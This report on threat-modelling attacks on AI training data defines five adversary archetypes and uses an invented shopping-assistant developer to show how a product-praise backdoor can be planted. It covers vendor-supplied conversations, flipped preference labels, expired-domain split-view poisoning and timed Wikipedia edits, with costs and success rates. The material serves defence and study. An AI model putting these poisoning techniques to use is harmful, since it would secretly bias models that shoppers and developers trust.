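# Who attacks AI training data: external attackers, insiders, data vendors, labelling platforms and upstream suppliers

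## How training data reaches a model, and what an attack on it changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A language model learns its behaviour from examples (web pages, sample conversations, human ratings of its answers), so an attacker who can change enough of the right examples can change that behaviour without direct access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attacker who controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples.

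That description fits both a stranger who edits a web page and an engineer with a grudge. Threat modellers, the security specialists who work out in advance who might attack a system and how, therefore sort attackers into adversary archetypes, which are named types defined by access, knowledge, resources and aim. Five archetypes cover most of the ways into training data: the external attacker, the malicious insider, the compromised data vendor, the labelling platform with its annotators, and the upstream supplier. They differ mainly in where they can reach the data, so it helps to start with the route the data takes.

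### One developer's pipeline

Pellard is an invented company that trains a language model to answer customers' questions for online shops. Its data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into the training set: collection, purchase, labelling, filtering and storage. Write access and trust boundaries matter at every step. Write access is the ability to add, change or remove items that the model will train on. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from one party's control to another's.

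Pellard begins with someone else's model. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* notes that developers frequently build on a pretrained model because training from scratch costs so much. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of raw writing. Pellard downloads the result, a base model, from a public hub, and the trust boundary lies at the download. Before that point, the model's makers, everyone who could influence their data, and whoever controls the account on the hub had write access. The downloaded model is a file of numbers that no one can read for hidden behaviour. Further training does not reliably remove such behaviour either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors (planted behaviours, defined below) survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

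Next, Pellard continues pretraining the model on scraped product pages, reviews and forum threads so that it learns about shopping. Almost anyone can post a review, so almost anyone could get text into this data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can reach pretraining data by placing content on the web, whereas attacks on later stages require access that arbitrary web users do not have. Dataset publishers also sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

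Someone who can edit a web page can only indirectly change the training set, because the page must still get through crawling, text extraction and quality filters, any of which may drop it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for measuring how much planted content survives these steps. There is too much text for people to check by reading. Vassilev and colleagues quote an estimate that training a 520-billion-parameter model efficiently takes 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

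For the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, Pellard wants a much smaller set of excellent examples. It buys a few thousand example conversations, written by retail experts, from a data vendor, a company that sells finished training data under contract. The boundary lies at delivery. Before then, the vendor's staff, its freelance writers and anyone who had broken into its systems could all change the conversations. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that an adversary could infiltrate them. Developers who don't buy data tend to use crowdsourced or community-made instruction data, which is no easier to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

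Pellard next collects human judgements. Its model writes two answers to the same customer question, and Pellard sends thousands of such pairs to a labelling platform, a service through which many workers label or rate items for a developer. Each worker, or annotator, marks the better answer in each pair they are given. These marks are called preference data. Developers usually use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The data crosses a trust boundary twice, when it goes to the platform and when it comes back. An annotator has write access only to the labels on their own pairs, while the platform's operators can in principle alter every label in the batch.

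All the data ends up in Pellard's own storage, where scripts remove duplicates and convert formats before training starts. No outside party supplies data at this step, but engineers, cleaning scripts and anyone with a leaked password may still be able to change what is stored. Google calls a change made here direct poisoning, because it alters the dataset itself, and calls contamination of a source before collection indirect poisoning. An attacker with a single leaked credential that allows modification can affect every model that later trains on the stored data.

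### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and label flipping

Suppose someone wants Pellard's model to praise the Norvane vacuum cleaner, also invented, whenever a customer mentions it. This modest commercial aim makes a good test case because no single poisoned item has to look wrong. A favourable opinion of a vacuum cleaner contains no malware or hate speech, and it may even be sincere.

Researchers have tested attacks with closely related aims. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) set up 50 pairs of rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Netflix over Amazon Prime Video, and generated 50 questions for each pair, each with one answer that took the attacker's side and one that did not. It used 40 of each pair's questions in the poisoned data and kept ten for testing. The attack counted as a success when the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability, which is a lower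 bar than open praise in every reply.

A simple poisoning attack would add thirty conversations to the purchased dataset, in each of which the sample shop assistant calls the Norvane the best on the market. Google also uses the word "poisoning" for accidental mislabelling and software bugs, because they can damage the model in the same way. This report uses it only for deliberate tampering, since accidents involve no adversary.

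A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first published example, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2017, targeted image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch, which served as the trigger, to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class.

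The trigger in the Norvane attack is the product's name. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, includes a similar backdoor with the sentiment reversed, in which the model learns to speak negatively about a target whenever a prompt discusses it. The training data pairs those negative answers with neutral answers about other subjects, which ties the behaviour to that target. *ToxScreen* rates this the stealthiest attack in its benchmark. A defender who searches inputs for odd words or inserted phrases finds none, and only someone who already suspects what the target is would think to test for it.

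Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack ordinarily requires control over both the training data and the input that later triggers the behaviour. When the trigger is a product name, Pellard's own customers supply that input, so the attacker needs to control only the training data.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to help Pellard much. Crude poisoning that degrades a model overall shows up in standard performance scores, but a competent backdoor attacker wants a strong effect when the trigger is present and unchanged behaviour when it is absent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* specifies this goal in its threat model. Pellard's model would still handle refunds and late parcels as well as before.

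Label flipping is poisoning that changes an item's label or rating but not the item itself. In preference data, if an annotator preferred answer A to answer B, written A ≻ B, the attacker records B ≻ A. The reward model then learns the wrong preference for the topic concerned, as *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes. For example, a customer asks whether the Norvane is good on stairs. Answer A says that it is heavy, and answer B says that it is superb. The flipped label marks B as the better answer, though both texts are exactly as Pellard sent them out. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats this as a more constrained attack than most because the attacker cannot add any text.

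*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates such flips from honest annotation errors, because the errors are random and an attacker chooses which labels to flip. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that Pellard collects 50,000 comparisons, and in 200 of them one answer flatters the Norvane more than the other. Honest annotators choose the flattering answer in 100 cases and the plainer one in 100. If 5% of all labels are random errors, 2,500 labels are wrong, but only about ten of those are in the Norvane group. Roughly five go in each direction, so the split stays near 100 to 100. An attacker who flips 80 of the labels that favoured the plainer answer moves the split to 180 to 20. Those 80 labels are 0.16% of the dataset, far less than the 5% error rate Pellard already tolerates.

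Experiments give mixed results on whether a lopsided split reaches the finished model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added poisoned comparisons to preference data so that a model would mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, then trained the model in rounds on the answers that the reward model scored highest. On HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, favourable mentions of "Cola" rose from 7.9% of replies after supervised fine-tuning to 55.5% after one round and 99.9% after three. On a second dataset, they rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%. The experiment injected whole comparisons, which an annotator limited to flipping labels could not do. The Norvane aim is therefore feasible under the right conditions, but those conditions can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

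### Altered data and stolen data

For poisoning, the most important question about a "data breach" is whether it altered data (an integrity breach) or exposed it (a confidentiality breach), and news reports of breaches at AI companies or their suppliers usually leave this unclear. If a thief copies Pellard's purchased conversations without changing the originals, Pellard has lost something it paid for and the experts who wrote them may have lost some privacy, but the model that trains on the files next week is unaffected. If the thief changes thirty conversations, the model may come out different, and people outside the company may never hear about the change.

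Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar distinction between integrity violations and what their field calls privacy compromises, but when discussing the latter they focus on information that leaks from finished models. Copying a dataset from a supplier's server is mostly an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

The public knows several real incidents only as confidentiality breaches. The intruders may also have poisoned the data undetected, since one stolen login may allow both reading and writing, but evidence of copying does not prove this. An investigator has to check whether the intruder had permission to write and whether the data still matches an earlier trusted copy. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, makes the comparison easy if someone recorded the hash before the intrusion.

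### Telling the five archetypes apart

Each of the five could plant the same praise for the Norvane.

- An external attacker has no job or contract in the pipeline and changes material, usually on the open web, that the developer will later collect.
- A malicious insider works for the developer and misuses the access that comes with the job.
- A compromised data vendor sells the developer finished data that an intruder, an employee or the company itself has altered.
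- A labelling platform, or an annotator working through it, returns false labels or ratings on items that the developer sent out.
- An upstream supplier publishes a dataset, model or tool that the developer or its vendor builds on, often without a contract, and passes along whatever someone planted in it.

Attackers can be classified by who held write access when the data changed, and by what right. An external attacker uses the public's freedom to publish, an insider uses a job as an employee, a data vendor uses a sales contract, an annotator or labelling platform uses a paid task, and an upstream supplier uses control over a release it maintains and others chose to download.

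An attack that uses a stolen password could fit more than one category. An intruder who uses a Pellard engineer's login to edit Pellard's storage has an insider's access but no authorization, and so counts as an external attacker. If the same intruder edits files at the vendor, it is a vendor case, because the altered data enters Pellard under the vendor's contract, past whatever checks Pellard applies to a paid supplier. By the same reasoning, a hijacked account on a model hub is an upstream case.

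Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) use a different scheme in *SoK*. They list eight roles around a model, among them data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider and model trainer, and note what each could tamper with. Their list follows the flow of work and has no separate role for the people who label data. This is a gap for preference data, because annotators' access differs from everyone else's.

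Applying the rule depends on a provenance record, a log of where data came from and who changed it. Suppose Pellard finds thirty conversations praising Norvane in its fine-tuning set. The conversations read the same whoever added them, so Pellard has to check the record. If they are missing from the file the vendor delivered, Pellard would suspect its own staff or someone using their logins. If they were in that file, it would suspect the vendor, unless the vendor had copied them from a public dataset, in which case it would investigate further upstream.

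## How threat modellers define an adversary archetype and write abuse cases from it

Once an attack has been found, Pellard can classify it by who had write access and on what authority. But before it buys any data, it needs descriptions of attackers it has not encountered, specific enough for an engineer to tell which of them a given safeguard would stop. Software engineers developed a way to write such descriptions for ordinary programs in the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers have since made it more formal.

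### Abuse cases

The technique starts from the use case, a short written account of one complete way of using a system. A use case for a cash machine runs from the customer inserting a card to the machine returning it, and includes what happens if the customer types the wrong PIN three times. The customer is an actor, a role that stands for many real people. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, applied the same format to attacks. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in the system.

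McDermott and Fox require an abuse case to end in actual harm. If an intruder learns a secret session key, they do not yet count that as an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to reveal a message or change stored data. They do count it if the intruder then posts the key on a public website. By that standard, thirty conversations in Pellard's fine-tuning set that praise the Norvane vacuum cleaner are an incomplete abuse case. The case also has to describe the trained assistant steering a shopper towards the Norvane, and it should state the harm in terms the shop would recognise: a customer bought a worse product on advice she took to be neutral.

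An abuse case should also describe the least privilege that would let the actor do the harm. Someone with total control of Pellard's servers can do anything, so an abuse case that starts there doesn't help a defender much. McDermott and Fox start from the minimum and then give the range of privileges an attacker might use, up to the highest level the defender plans to address. In the Norvane case, the minimum might be one freelance writer's account at the data vendor, and the maximum an administrator's login to Pellard's own storage. If Pellard listed only the administrator's login, it could fully secure its storage and still buy thirty bad conversations.

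Abuse cases describe each actor's resources, skills and objectives, while use cases include little about their actors. Resources include helpers and time as well as tools, and objectives are long-term goals that an actor may pursue through several abuse cases. McDermott and Fox's example system is an online teaching lab where students practise attacks and defences. Two of its actors are the Script Kiddie, who wants to show off by breaking into a large number of systems, and the Nazgul, whose aims include industrial espionage, terrorism and war. Both might get in through the same flaw, but a defender would expect them to differ in how long they keep trying and what they do once inside.

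These are already adversary archetypes, except that McDermott and Fox record access in the abuse case rather than in the description of the actor. For training data, access belongs with the actor, because an annotator and someone who posts product reviews may have the same skills and aim but be able to change quite different things.

To identify adversaries, the modeller first goes through the system's legitimate actors and, for each one who might attempt harm, adds a malicious counterpart as a separate actor. The lab's Student gets a Malicious Student, who might copy a classmate's solution. McDermott and Fox keep the two actors separate to show that a different role is active during the abuse, and they remark that some customers are very sensitive about any discussion of insider threats. The modeller adds outside intruders only after this step. At Pellard, the first step would produce four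 of the five archetypes: a malicious engineer, vendor, annotator and publisher of base models.

The modeller then names the abuse cases for each actor and adds detail as the design becomes clearer. Nobody knows yet where the flaws will be, so each abuse case covers a family of interactions. McDermott and Fox sometimes draw the family as a tree, with the whole system at the root, its subsystems as branches and the targeted resource as a leaf. Each path from root to leaf is a different way to do the same harm. For the fine-tuning set, one path runs through the vendor's editing tool, another through the folder where the vendor delivers files, and a third through Pellard's cleaning script. McDermott and Fox also warn against excessive detail. Two password thefts that differ only in the thief's command shell are one abuse case. Unlikely cases can clutter a model too, though they urge caution before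 discarding any. They say their experience with the method is limited.

Misuse cases are a related technique that also builds on use cases. Torabi Dashti and Radomirović's *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* describes them as a method for eliciting, documenting and communicating security requirements. Misuse-case templates give more detail about the attacker's actions and the countermeasures, and they can cover accidents as well as attacks. Abuse-case templates give more detail about the attacker, so they are better suited to analysing who attacks training data.

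### An adversary as seven sets

Duddu and colleagues replace the prose description with a tuple, which is an ordered list with fixed slots. Each slot holds a set, so it can contain more than one value:

TM = (objective, role, capability, optimization, model knowledge, interaction, data knowledge)

TM stands for threat model. The table explains the slots and fills them in for a compromised data vendor whose staff have agreed to plant praise for the Norvane in the conversations they sell to Pellard.

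| Slot | What it records | Values available | The vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The attack the adversary wants to carry out | Poisoning, backdoor, model theft and six others | Backdoor |
| Role | The adversary's place in the pipeline | Data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider, client | Data provider |
| Capability | Whether the adversary breaks the rules of that role | Honest-but-curious (follows the rules but exploits what it sees) or malicious | Malicious |
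| Optimization | Whether the adversary adjusts its attack after seeing the model's answers | Adaptive or non-adaptive | Non-adaptive |
| Model knowledge | What the adversary knows about the model's design and parameters | From no access to full knowledge | No access |
| Interaction | How often the adversary can query the model | Never, once, a limited number of times, or without limit | Never |
| Data knowledge | How far the adversary's own data overlaps with the training data, and whether it has correct answers to test the attack against | No, partial or full overlap, with or without answers | Partial overlap, with answers |

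The vendor delivers the conversations before Pellard trains on them, so there is no finished model for it to query or learn from. The overlap is partial because the vendor knows the conversations it wrote but has not seen the reviews and forum threads that Pellard scraped.

Those entries stop being accurate when Pellard launches its assistant, because anyone at the vendor can then chat with it on a shop's website. The role slot becomes {data provider, client}, and the interaction slot allows queries. If Pellard orders a second batch of conversations, the vendor can check whether the first batch worked and write the next one accordingly, which makes the vendor an adaptive adversary. Pellard's threat model for the first delivery would understate the danger of the second.

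Of the five archetypes, the data vendor fits the role list best. An external attacker who posts text on the web is a data owner, because Duddu and colleagues use that role for sources of raw data, including scraped web pages. An upstream supplier could be a data owner, a code provider or a model provider, depending on what it publishes. The list has no role for the annotator or the malicious insider.

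A modeller can force the insider into this scheme as a data provider, since a data provider turns raw data into a training set, as an engineer on Pellard's data team does. The engineer's tuple could then match the vendor's in every slot, but Pellard would defend against the two differently. It can inspect a vendor's delivery before accepting it, but an engineer works on the data after that inspection, so Pellard needs something like a rule that a second person approves each change.

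Duddu and colleagues designed the list so that others could extend it by adding a role and specifying its remaining slots. An annotator role would help, but the tuple also lacks a slot for what the adversary can change. The "capability" slot records only whether the adversary follows the rules, so write access stays implicit in the role. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) handle this better in one respect, because they note separately whether an attack requires altering training samples or labels. But they classify label flipping as an attack meant to lower a model's overall performance, which leaves out targeted flips like the Norvane ones.

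An eighth slot for write access would distinguish all three cases. The annotator's entry would be "the labels on assigned pairs", the vendor's "any conversation before delivery", and the engineer's "anything in storage".

### When two adversaries collude

Duddu and colleagues use the tuple to predict when two adversaries gain by cooperating. They define collusion as explicit coordination in which one adversary carries out an attack and another uses the outcome to improve a different attack. They point to crime markets where one person sells compromised data that others use for identity theft, and see no reason why machine learning should be exempt.

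In one kind of collusion, one person poisons the training data and another attacks the finished model. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a particular person's complaint was among the conversations Pellard trained on. This attack, called membership inference, works because models behave slightly differently on records they were trained on. Models also memorise unusual records more than common ones. A poisoner at the vendor can exploit both tendencies by adding data that increases the number of unusual records in the training set and makes the model's behaviour on training records more distinctive. The outsider, chatting as an ordinary customer, can then tell more easily whether the complaint was included.

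To predict when two adversaries might collude, Duddu and colleagues list the properties of the model and data that each attack increases, and those that each attack depends on. Collusion is plausible if the first attack increases a property that helps the second, and unlikely if it increases one that hinders the second. If the two attacks have no properties in common, the method can't predict either way. The modeller also has to discount whatever the second adversary already has, since someone with a copy of the training data doesn't need clues about it. Duddu and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic based on correlations.

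They tested five predictions. The one involving training data was that poisoning a model makes it harder to steal by training a copy on its answers. Using a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, they planted a backdoor with a white patch as the trigger and then had a thief query the model. With 25,000 queries to a clean model, the thief's copy gave the same answer as the original 66.55% of the time. At the lowest poisoning rate they tried, agreement fell to 40.14%. That fits the prediction, but the poisoning had also cut the target's own accuracy from 62.24% to 33.69%. A copy may agree less with a model that has become erratic, so the result is weak evidence about a careful backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact. On an easier set with ten classes, where the poisoning did less damage to the target, agreement fell only from 89.58% to 84.39%.

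Duddu and colleagues say that their notation permits an operation for combining two adversaries, but they do not write one out. The obvious candidate is to merge the tuples slot by slot. For the vendor (TM₁) and the customer who wants to identify a training record (TM₂), the slots that differ most would give:

- objective: {backdoor} ∪ {membership inference} = {backdoor, membership inference}
- role: {data provider} ∪ {client} = {data provider, client}
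- interaction: {never} ∪ {limited number of queries} = {never, limited number of queries}

The merged tuple describes the most the pair could do if they shared everything, and it looks the same as the tuple of a single vendor employee who also shops online. It omits the order of events, although the poisoning has to come first. It also hides how little the two may share, since the vendor might sell the customer only one hint. Keeping both tuples and noting what the first adversary passes to the second preserves that information.

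The framework does not cover two adversaries who both act before or during training, though for data pipelines this pairing may be more worrying than the ones it covers. The Norvane's maker could pay a writer at the vendor to plant praise in the example conversations and an annotator to prefer answers that contain it. Each would make a few changes in a different part of Pellard's operations, and whoever checks the purchased conversations may never see the preference data. Duddu and colleagues' tables do not predict whether the two sets of changes would reinforce each other.

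### Whether to start from attackers or from assets

Many security specialists distrust methods that begin with the attacker. Pellard, for example, doesn't know who will attack it. A team that pictures a vengeful engineer will protect whatever that engineer would target. Write access to the delivery folder doesn't depend on the attacker's motives, but the team may spend an afternoon discussing those motives and never check who has that access.

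The main alternative starts from assets, the things an attacker would want to read, change or disable. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), of Intel, describe such a method in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They criticise frameworks that start from attacks, such as MITRE's ATLAS, more than those that start from named attackers. With an attack-first framework, a defender checks whether each step of a known attack could succeed against the product. The defender has to repeat this for every new attack and needs to see inside every part of the pipeline, which developers who buy datasets and download base models usually can't do.

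Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from weaknesses to attacks. They name eight types of AI asset, including datasets, model parameters, inputs and outputs, and nine capabilities that an adversary may gain over them. Four are ways of reading an asset, from seeing all of it to observing only how often a system uses it. Another four are ways of changing an asset, and the last is disruption. For each weakness already listed, the defender records which capability it would give an adversary over which asset, and can then compare those capabilities with what any attack, old or new, requires. The defender also writes down and justifies an assumption about the security of components bought from outside.

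One rule in the method suits training data particularly well. An adversary with a capability over part of an asset also has a capability, usually a weaker one, over the whole. That capability weakens again as it passes to whatever depends on the asset. Labels count as part of a dataset, so an annotator who can set any label on her own pairs can contribute to Pellard's preference data without controlling it, and can influence the reward model through that data. The method therefore identifies the annotator's attack, which Duddu and colleagues' eight roles miss, without needing a list that names annotators.

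*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen assets, including the labelling process. It then defines attackers by eleven kinds of access, including access to labels, and by a separate list of kinds of knowledge. But all eight poisoning techniques it describes require the adversary to manipulate training samples. None relies on access to labels alone, and the paper describes no attack by the people who do the labelling.

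That is roughly the argument for describing actors. A stranger who posts reviews, a writer at the vendor and a Pellard engineer can all add text that the model will train on, so they hold the same capability over the same asset. Pellard can filter the stranger's text, reject the writer's delivery under the contract, and require a colleague to approve the engineer's change. To choose among these controls, it has to know which side of a trust boundary the person is on and who let them across it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' written assumptions about suppliers also require knowing who the actors are. Before Pellard assumes that nobody can alter a conversation after its author submits it, someone has to ask the vendor who its editors are.

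The objection to attacker-first modelling is strongest against elaborate characters with motives and backstories. It is much weaker against archetypes drawn from a list of people with write access, because that list comes from the pipeline and involves little imagination. It makes sense to map the data first, as with Pellard, then identify who can change each part, and only then consider what those people might want.

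Interviews with practitioners give some support to modelling the whole pipeline. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems. Participants tended to think about the security of entire workflows, whereas most academic work examines a single model. They also mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary security, sometimes moving from fooling a classifier to cryptographic keys in the same sentence. Bieringer and colleagues treat this as confusion, which is right for some attacks, but the two subjects overlap for training data because a stolen password may be all an attacker needs to edit the files. The sample was small and came only from firms with fewer than 200 employees, so the findings can't be generalised to the whole industry.

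### How much access real attackers have

A clear description of an attacker can still assume more access than anyone would have in practice. Grosse and colleagues tested whether the research literature makes this mistake. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

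In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. Research and practice differed most clearly in how much data an attacker could alter. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, in which 13 assumed that the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training set and three assumed more. Among 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30% and 12 assumed less. As a rough measure of what an outsider could reach, the survey asked what share of training data came from public sources. Of the respondents, 30.3% said none and another 20.4% said under 10%. At most an estimated 10.7% fell in the 10% to 30% range that most of the experiments had studied. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker".

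The same survey shows how an outsider might attack a model even when its training dataset is closed to outsiders. Among respondents with closed datasets, 47.1% also used no public data, so an outsider had no obvious way to tamper with what they trained on. But 10% of respondents with closed datasets took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources, where an attacker might change it before collection. Almost half of all respondents, 48.1%, fine-tuned someone else's models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular base model can reach those who fine-tune it without touching their data.

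The public share of a dataset is an upper limit on what an outsider could alter, since someone who can edit a few web pages doesn't control the rest of the web. But respondents could report only the access they knew about. A data vendor with an intruder in its systems, a resentful engineer or a bribed annotator would not show up in an answer about whether third parties can reach the training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real threat levels may be higher for this reason. Their figures therefore apply mainly to external attackers and, through the question about third-party models, to upstream suppliers. They provide almost no information about insiders, data vendors or labelling platforms.

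The survey also covers AI of every kind, and many respondents worked with small datasets unlike the text used to train a language model. If an attacker needs roughly the same number of samples however large the dataset grows, as the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* states, percentages matter less for language models. So the survey supports the conclusion that many older experiments assumed attackers could alter a larger share of the data than outsiders usually can, but it does not show that attackers lack the access they need.

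Respondents' knowledge of security had no measurable relationship with how open their systems were. The only statistically significant links were that people who knew more about AI, and companies further along in using it, relied less on public data, and these links were weak. An attacker's access may therefore result from business decisions made without attackers in mind, so threat modellers have good reason to determine that access from the pipeline itself rather than from the threat model in an attack paper.

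### The abuse-case card

An abuse case for training data can fit on a card with seven fields. Actor, access and steps come from McDermott and Fox. Knowledge has its own field because machine-learning attacks differ so much in how much knowledge they require. Cost covers what McDermott and Fox call resources and skills. It matters because, as Grosse and colleagues argue, attackers go ahead only when the benefit exceeds the cost. The last two fields record what a defender could notice and what they could do.

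The right-hand column shows the card filled in for a smaller version of the vendor attack, carried out by one dishonest freelancer instead of a complicit company.

| Field | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The archetype, the person's position and the aim | Compromised data vendor: a freelance writer whom the Norvane's maker pays to promote it |
| Access | The least write access that would do, and the right behind it | The writer's own conversations, under the vendor's contract with Pellard |
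| Knowledge | What the actor must know about the data, the model and the checks | That the buyer is training a shopping assistant; nothing about the model |
| Cost | Money, time, skill and helpers | A bribe and a few days of ordinary writing |
| Steps | The attack in general terms, up to the actual harm | The writer slips favourable conversations in among honest ones; the vendor delivers them; Pellard trains on them; the assistant recommends the Norvane to shoppers who would have been better off with something else |
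| Trace | What record remains, and who holds it | The writer's name against each conversation, in the vendor's files |
| Control | The measure most likely to stop the attack, and where it applies | A count of brand mentions for each writer, before Pellard accepts the delivery |

The trace and control fields have to agree. Thirty favourable mentions of one vacuum cleaner across a few thousand conversations might pass for popularity, but they would be hard to explain if they all came from the same writer. Pellard can count mentions by writer only if the vendor passes on who wrote what, and a vendor has commercial reasons to keep its freelancers anonymous. If the contract doesn't require names or at least consistent pseudonyms, the trace exists but Pellard can't use it, so it can't carry out the control listed on the card.

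Changing the actor changes most of the card even when the harm stays the same. Suppose an intruder breaks into the vendor's systems and edits thirty finished conversations by several honest writers. The attacker now needs the skill to break in, and the vendor's files attribute the edited conversations to innocent people. Counting mentions per writer would probably miss the attack. A better control is to have the vendor record a hash of each conversation when its author submits it, store the hash where the intruder can't reach it, and have Pellard compare the hashes with the files it receives. This wouldn't catch the bribed freelancer, because her conversations arrive exactly as she wrote them.

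Real incidents rarely provide enough information to fill in all seven fields. The access field is often blank because breach reports seldom establish whether the intruder had write access. Experiments tend to specify the attacker's knowledge and steps precisely but assume access. A blank field is more useful than a guess because it shows the defender what to ask the supplier next.

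## The external attacker: poisoning data that a developer will collect

For an external attacker without a stolen password, the access field on the card should list anything that the public may post or edit. This attacker has no login or contract, so they can only change public material and hope that somebody collects it.

An attacker who posts poisoned text can't be sure that a developer will train on it. Suppose the maker of the Norvane posts two hundred glowing reviews in March. Pellard may have finished crawling in February. If it crawls in April, the reviews still have to get past its text extraction and quality filters, and Pellard may then train on only a random sample of what is left. The maker can't see any of this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* assumes an attacker in the same position, who has no access to the developer's code, data or model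 and doesn't know which pages its crawler will visit. But some developers publish their filtering tools, so an attacker can run a text through them before posting it.

Most research on poisoning assumed that the poisoned items were already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could be confident of getting them there.

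### Buying an expired domain

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million, each with a caption for the image found there. Publishing the images themselves would take a lot of storage and raise privacy and copyright problems, so people training on the dataset download each image from its original site. Someone who does this two years after the list was made may receive a different image from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

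The simplest version of the attack requires only a domain name. Site owners rent their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register those names and control what every later download from those addresses returns. The attacker can read the published list of addresses and captions but can't add addresses or change the captions.

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. Only some of those domains were for sale, and the researchers ranked these by images per dollar. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of a dataset for $60 a year, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, and at least 0.05% of LAION-400M for $1,000. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025)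 and partner agencies repeat these prices, which cover only the domains, in joint guidance.

An old list is worth attacking only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error to every request and logged the visitors. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed images. Even with this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

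They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Newly released lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its developers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the earliest had lapsed by then.

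Pellard would run the same risk if it trained on pages from a public list of product reviews. A hobbyist who used to review vacuum cleaners could let her domain lapse, and the Norvane's maker could buy it. Anyone who then downloaded the listed pages would get the maker's text from an address that the list's compilers had checked.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Someone who buys a domain controls it for as long as they pay, but someone who vandalises a Wikipedia article usually controls it for only minutes before other editors undo the change. According to Carlini and colleagues, about half of these reversions come within five minutes.

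Wikipedia forbids crawlers, so developers train on the full snapshots it publishes instead of the live site. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Copying takes nearly a day and follows a fixed order, so an outsider can estimate when a given article will be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the article shortly before that moment. Editors may soon remove the edit from the live page, but it stays in the snapshot permanently.

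The edit has to arrive before the copy is made and last until then. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the attacker's success as an average over all articles:

share captured = average of [chance that nobody reverts the edit before the copy × (1 if the edit arrives in time, 0 if it is late)]

An attacker who edits earlier is less likely to be late but gives other editors more time to notice. The average was 6.5% at the best compromise between these two risks.

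Carlini and colleagues estimated the 6.5% figure from Wikipedia's edit histories and made no edits themselves. The estimate assumes that someone could try to edit every article, which they acknowledge Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing speed would prevent. It also assumes the best timing, which they chose with hindsight. Both assumptions could make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because it allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker with a few targets could try again. The figure is therefore better read as a rough chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could corrupt.

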